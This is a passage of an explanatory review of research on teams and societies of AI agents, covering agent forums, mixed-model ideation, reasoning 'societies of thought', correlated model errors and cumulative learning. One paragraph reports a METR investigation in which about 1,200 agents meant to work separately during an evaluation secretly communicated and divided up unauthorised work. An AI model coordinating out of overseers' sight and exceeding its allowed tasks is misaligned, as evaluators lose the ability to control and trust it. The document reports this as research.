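Two easier tasks helped explain the failure. In 103 school arithmetic problems, the researchers spread the necessary facts over several comments. No other agent replied to 93 of these posts, but 11 of the 12 replies that attempted a solution were right, so the agents that took part could combine facts from different sources. In the other task, an agent only had to read the last number in a discussion and post the next one. Of the 50 posts, 35 received no reply, and only six of the 17 replies continued the count correctly.

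The MoltBook community failed mainly because its agents seldom responded to one another. This is good evidence that putting many agents on one site does not make them work together. Almost none of the two million agents worked on the questions, so the result does not show what that many could do if they tried. MoltBook also had nobody in the role that Irina Krush played in the Kasparov game.

### Combining models with different strengths

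Copies of one model share its gaps, so a team of different models might have more to gain. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 155 open questions, such as how to deliver gene-editing tools into particular kinds of cell. A model kept proposing ideas until one was too similar to an earlier idea or did not make enough sense. Its score was the average number of acceptable ideas per question.

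The best single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, scored about 35. Different models were strongest in different sciences. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in the physics of solids and liquids but less well in nanoscience.

The researchers then had the five best models take turns at random, with the stronger ones contributing more often. Each model saw all the earlier ideas. This team beat its best member, even when the weaker of the five contributed more often. The team did even better when all five models proposed an idea at each step and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose one. But a team of the best model from each of five companies did worse than the best single model. Its members were more varied, but some were too weak.

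So a combination can beat its best member at this task, although Mathur and colleagues did not compare them using the same amount of work. The team that proposed five ideas at a time did about five times as much work for each idea it kept. The strongest model could also have written five ideas and chosen among them. The team that took turns provides better evidence, because it needed only one response for each new idea.

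The scoring may still favour mixed teams, because a single model's run ends when it repeats itself, and a different model is less likely to repeat the same idea. Ideas also had to score only 15 out of 100 for making sense, as judged by another AI model. Nobody tested whether the ideas would work, so a higher score means more ideas but not necessarily better ones.

Mathur and colleagues also sent each question to the model that had scored highest in that science. This method matched or beat the best single model in every field, but that was almost guaranteed because the researchers had picked each field's model using results from the same questions. A fair test would choose the models on one set of questions and score them on another.

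Other experiments with mixed teams had varied results. In the flag game, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate but made different kinds of error. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on finding facts across websites. Those with a lead agent scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2 points higher. Differences between members seem to help most when the members are similarly able, or when the weaker ones cannot do much damage.

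### Which teams beat one agent

Teams of agents are most promising on tasks whose parts can be done separately and whose results someone can check and combine, such as financial research. Teams also suit listing ideas, since one member can continue when another runs out. When each step depends on the last, a team uses part of its budget on messages and gains little from them. A team can still help with such tasks if a single agent would lose track of the material.

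The apparent gain also depends on the baseline. One attempt by a single agent is the easiest baseline for a team to beat, and a single agent with the same budget as the team is much harder. Even the gain in finance has not been tested against the hardest baseline, a single agent that writes several complete reports and then selects or merges the best parts. It is therefore unclear how much of the rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent came from collaboration.

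As models improve, a single agent will do well on more of the existing tests, leaving less room for a team to do better. But developers are giving agents much larger jobs, and none of these experiments was nearly as large as the Bun translation. A test at that scale would have to compare the quality of the finished code as well as the time it took.

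## How a society of AI agents could differ from a human one

The mixed results of today's agent teams leave open what larger or better-organised groups could do. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, *Science*, 2026) argues that AI will make its greatest advances through such groups, and that the idea of a future superintelligence as one enormous, self-improving mind is almost certainly wrong.

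### Why AI might grow socially

Evans and colleagues say that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new kind of group rather than from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their social groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate work for longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so Evans and colleagues call the accounting system "functionally more intelligent" than he was.

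Evans and colleagues see AI as the next step. Language models learned from what people had written for one another, and agents can now form groups of their own. An agent with a hard problem can start copies of itself, give each a part and combine the results, and each copy can divide its part in the same way. Evans and colleagues would also build institutions for agents. A court works because the judge, attorneys and jury have defined roles, whoever fills them, and agents could have similar roles, including checking one another. Almost none of a century's research on human teams has been applied to AI reasoning, so today's teams of agents may do poorly because they are badly organised.

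The history has the same weakness as other collective-brain accounts, because evidence that groups mattered does not rule out that individual brains mattered too. The essay also cites MoltBook as an early glimpse of an agent society, but the Superminds Test found that agents there rarely replied to one another. Much recent progress, such as the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, came from better individual models. Evans and colleagues' answer to this last point is that even a single reasoning model contains a society.

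### A debate inside one model

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other areas. The researchers used a separate AI model to count signs of conversation in the text, such as asking a question and answering it, switching to another approach or disagreeing with an earlier step. The share of problems on which the model asked and answered its own questions was 34.5 percentage points higher for R1 than for V3, even after adjusting for text length. In one chemistry problem, the separate AI model identified five voices in R1's working, including a sceptical checker.

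These counts show that conversational text and better reasoning are correlated. To test whether one causes the other, the researchers found a pattern in a smaller model's internal activity that appeared with words like "Oh!" in conversations. They amplified it while the model worked on 1,024 number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, with the solution (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. When they suppressed the pattern instead, accuracy fell to 23.8 percent.

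The change clearly improved the model's results, but a society may not be the reason. The altered model also checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle, and a person working alone who kept asking "wait, is that right?" would probably solve more puzzles too. If conversation itself were responsible, amplifying other conversational patterns should also have helped a lot, but patterns chosen at random from that group beat non-conversational ones by only about four percentage points. The experiment changed one small model in one arithmetic game, which is narrow support for Evans and colleagues' claim that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of models like R1 on hard problems.

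In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a small model only for right answers and correct formatting, but it still began to question itself and compare approaches. They also trained some models on written dialogues and others on monologues that solved the same problems correctly. After 40 steps of further training, one model that had started with dialogues reached about 38 percent accuracy, while the same model started on monologues reached 28. This is better evidence that dialogue helps a model learn, although the dialogues may have contained more examples of checking.

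Kim, Lai and colleagues leave open whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining it. All the voices come from the same parameters and were trained on the same text, so none has information the others lack. Researchers also cannot run one voice, such as the sceptical checker, alone to test whether the group does better. "Society" therefore describes how the reasoning is organised, and the description may be useful if it leads to better training. It could also help explain why a debate between several agents often adds so little, since a single agent's reasoning may already include a debate.

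### Collective stupidity

Network scientist Petter Holme disagreed with the essay by Evans and his colleagues in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, arguing that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. In the past, collective intelligence may have outweighed the stupidity and produced the knowledge that AI models learned from. If the two now balance, neither people nor AI agents will get much further. Holme says nobody knows which of these accounts is right.

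Holme's main evidence is that science now yields less for the effort put into it. That could be a sign of stupidity, but science would also slow down if the easier discoveries had already been made. He also distrusts promises of breakthroughs from people who stand to gain from them, and Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas all have positions at Google. Their evidence should be checked for that reason, but working at Google doesn't make them wrong.

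Holme admits that his post argues from human society, and his most useful suggestion is to stop doing so. AI agents can differ from people in ways that make a group of them stronger or weaker.

### Copying an expert

Arbital lists several things that a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips could do and a company cannot. The AI could carry out each step of its thinking faster and improve its own basic methods of thinking. It could enlarge a single mind instead of hiring more people who have to talk to one another, and it could run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Today's agents have these advantages partly or not at all.

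AI agents, unlike people, can be copied. Training a surgeon takes years, and the next surgeon has to start from the beginning. A developer can copy a trained model, with all its skills, as easily as any other file.

Exact copying also removes the variation that improvement depends on. In Henrich's model of how populations lose skills, the skill of identical copies would stay the same from one generation to the next. A population of such copies, however small, would never forget how to make a fishing net, but it would not make a better one unless the copies tried different things.

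Many copies help with work that can be divided, as at Bun, but they help less when they all attempt the same problem. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) measured how much the written reasoning of different agents overlapped. The overlap grew as the researchers added agents and shrank as they made the agents more varied.

### Faster messages and shared memory

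Yudkowsky blamed people's poor teamwork on how little information speech carries. Agents can write and read much faster than people, but most of them still communicate in words. AI models could instead send each other the numbers they compute internally, which no human team can do.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the best size for a team of agents depends on how they communicate. When agents debated in ordinary text, the most efficient number was one. A structured shared workspace supported larger teams if the agents' errors were not too similar. A method that combined explicit agreements with internal messages supported five to ten agents, which is still far from the single large mind that Arbital describes.

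Faster communication can hurt when agents should be exploring different ideas. Too much contact had this effect on people in the virtual-remedy experiment. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites similar results for AI. Agents that communicated heavily settled too early on one scientific idea, and populations without a leader developed shared biases.

Shared memory has a similar drawback. A company loses much of what an employee knows when the employee leaves, while a group of agents can keep a complete record that every new agent reads before starting. But a wrong entry in that record can mislead every agent at once, so the record's reliability depends on how well its entries are checked.

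### Common and conflicting aims

Arbital's copies cooperate perfectly because they all have the same goal, while human employees also want promotions, shorter hours and credit for their work. Today's agents have no careers to protect, but copies of one model may still get in one another's way when they are given different tasks, as they did at Bun. Some conflict is useful, as Sumner's sceptical reviewers showed, and Evans and colleagues also see disagreement as a resource.

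METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately during an evaluation, found a way to communicate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and divided up unauthorised work. This is strong evidence that agents can coordinate unprompted, but it does not show that the group was smarter than one agent, because nobody gave a single agent the same total computation for comparison.

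Agents competing for a scarce resource can do worse as they become more sophisticated. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson (2026) tested seven agents built on language models far smaller than today's leading ones. In each round, every agent either tried to use a shared resource, such as a charging point for electric cars, or held back. If too many tried, they overloaded the resource and the agents that held back won the round. Otherwise, the agents that used it won.

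In the simplest population, identical agents tried to use a shared resource at random. In the most advanced, agents used different models to predict demand, learned from experience and formed groups. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest population overloaded it least often. The advanced populations almost never overloaded it when it had room for more than about 60 percent of the agents.

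With room for only one agent, the most advanced population overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds. The simple agents each tried with a probability of one in seven. The chance that two or more of them tried in the same round was

1 − (6/7)⁷ − 7 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁶ = 0.26

The simple agents did well partly because Johnson had set each one's chance of trying equal to its fair share of the capacity, which solved the problem without requiring them to be intelligent. The advanced populations had more variety and could learn, but their models were still tiny, so they were not more intelligent in the usual sense. Johnson cites a closer test of the title's claim. Mori and colleagues put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 into the same game and found that the larger, more capable models did worse.

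Scarcity hurts some agents but not others. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents used energy by thinking and earned it by doing jobs. When the researchers halved the number of jobs, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds, but three small models lasted to the end. Two of the five agents even became more efficient in the cooperative version.

People face the same problem with roads and fisheries, and they often deal with it by giving each person a fixed share. Johnson did much the same for his simplest agents. His result supports one point made by Evans and colleagues, that good rules may help a group more than smarter members do.

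### Mistakes from common training

People grow up with different teachers, books and experiences. Most language models learn from much of the same text, even when rival companies build them. A large group of such models may therefore produce few independent answers.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

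Some of this agreement may come from the questions. People also choose tempting wrong answers, and if the answer key is wrong, two models that give the same right answer will both be marked wrong. Comparing models with people is therefore more informative. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Earlier research put the figure for human forecasters at roughly 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is loose because the people answered different questions, but the gap is large.

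For groups of models that judge other models' work, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine models. It converts such correlations into a number of independent votes with the formula

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the correlation. Nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than 2.6.

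In the earlier model of shared mistakes, the probability c that all members give the same answer equals the correlation between any two members' errors. If c is 0.391 and each member is right 70 percent of the time, the group's accuracy can't exceed 1 − 0.3 × 0.391, or about 88 percent. The nine judges had different accuracies, so this figure illustrates the effect of their correlation but does not predict their score.

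The simple model also leaves out the possibility that mistakes cluster on misleading questions. Suppose 35 percent of questions are misleading, and each member gets 31 percent of those right and 91 percent of the others. Average accuracy is still 70 percent and the correlation is still about 0.39. But an infinitely large group would get every misleading question wrong, so it would score only 65 percent, less than one member alone.

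*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, as a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that something the members share makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right. If that never happens, a large enough group still reaches the right answer, though it needs more members when their errors are correlated.

The simple model also leaves out differences between members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another version of the same model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that a simple majority may not be the best rule. When approving something bad does more harm than rejecting something good, for example, shared errors can change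 how many votes a committee should require.

Whether a majority vote beats the group's best member also depends on how far ahead that member is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, although some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. The panel of nine judges beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one set of questions and lost by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two others. But the 21 judges in *SynthAVE* did better together than any of them did alone, even though their errors had an average correlation of 0.36. A group whose members make similar mistakes can still beat its best member, though this is harder.

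### Similar ideas

Shared training may also limit the range of ideas a group produces. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71 to 82 percent on a measure that compares the meanings of texts.

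In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, but the rest included many other images, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. They also showed that the similarity scores are high partly because the answers respond to the same request. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, their similarity exceeded 80 percent in 20 to 32 percent of cases. Pairs in the original study exceeded 80 percent two to three times as often, so the shared request explains only part of the similarity.

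Neither study asked people for metaphors, and many people would probably have chosen a river too, so it is unclear whether a group of models has fewer ideas than a group of people. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the instructions reliably produced more varied answers. Developers may therefore be able to get more varied ideas without training new models, but different instructions do not give a model knowledge it lacks.

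### Knowledge across generations

Evans and colleagues expect each generation of agents to start from what the last one learned, as people did with language and writing. A few experiments have looked for signs of this.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving to others for ten generations. The more successful half of each generation survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. The experiment could not show whether good strategies spread because they succeeded or whether each model tended to rewrite any strategy in the same direction. Separating these explanations would require a comparison group in which survival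 did not depend on success.

In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents invented languages and passed some of them on to new agents. This is the clearest parallel with human culture, because some of the new agents could not have invented those languages alone. The paper concludes that current models have the foundations for cumulative culture. It does not claim that the languages kept improving over many generations, as human tools did.

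Other agent societies failed to build on what they had. *TerraLingua* (2026) reports that agents extended one another's creations and formed institutions when they faced some pressure to survive, had limited abilities and could leave things behind for others. Without a suitable balance of these conditions, the societies collapsed or stopped developing, even when the agents were more intelligent or more creative.

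The strongest evidence of accumulated skill comes from *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025). Four small models solved mathematical problems separately, and a solution was kept only if all the other models accepted it. The clearest accepted solutions went into a shared memory, and the models then trained on them. Their scores on four tests of mathematics and science rose steadily over many rounds. The table shows results averaged over the four models, and each of the last three rows shows the results with one part of the method removed.

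| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 41.5 |
| Best method without peers | 50.4 |
| Full method | 54.8 |
| Without shared memory | 49.6 |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5 |
| Without checking by peers | 37.8 |

The full method added 13.3 points, but a model could gain 8.9 of them by training without peers. The other 4.4 points are the better measure of what the group contributed, though some of them may come from the extra computation four models use to check one another. Without the checking, as the last row shows, the models ended up worse than when they started because they were learning from one another's mistakes.

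Checking by peers can miss errors that the peers share because they had similar training. If all four models had wrongly subtracted the five small kiwis, they would have unanimously accepted the wrong answer, stored it and trained on it.
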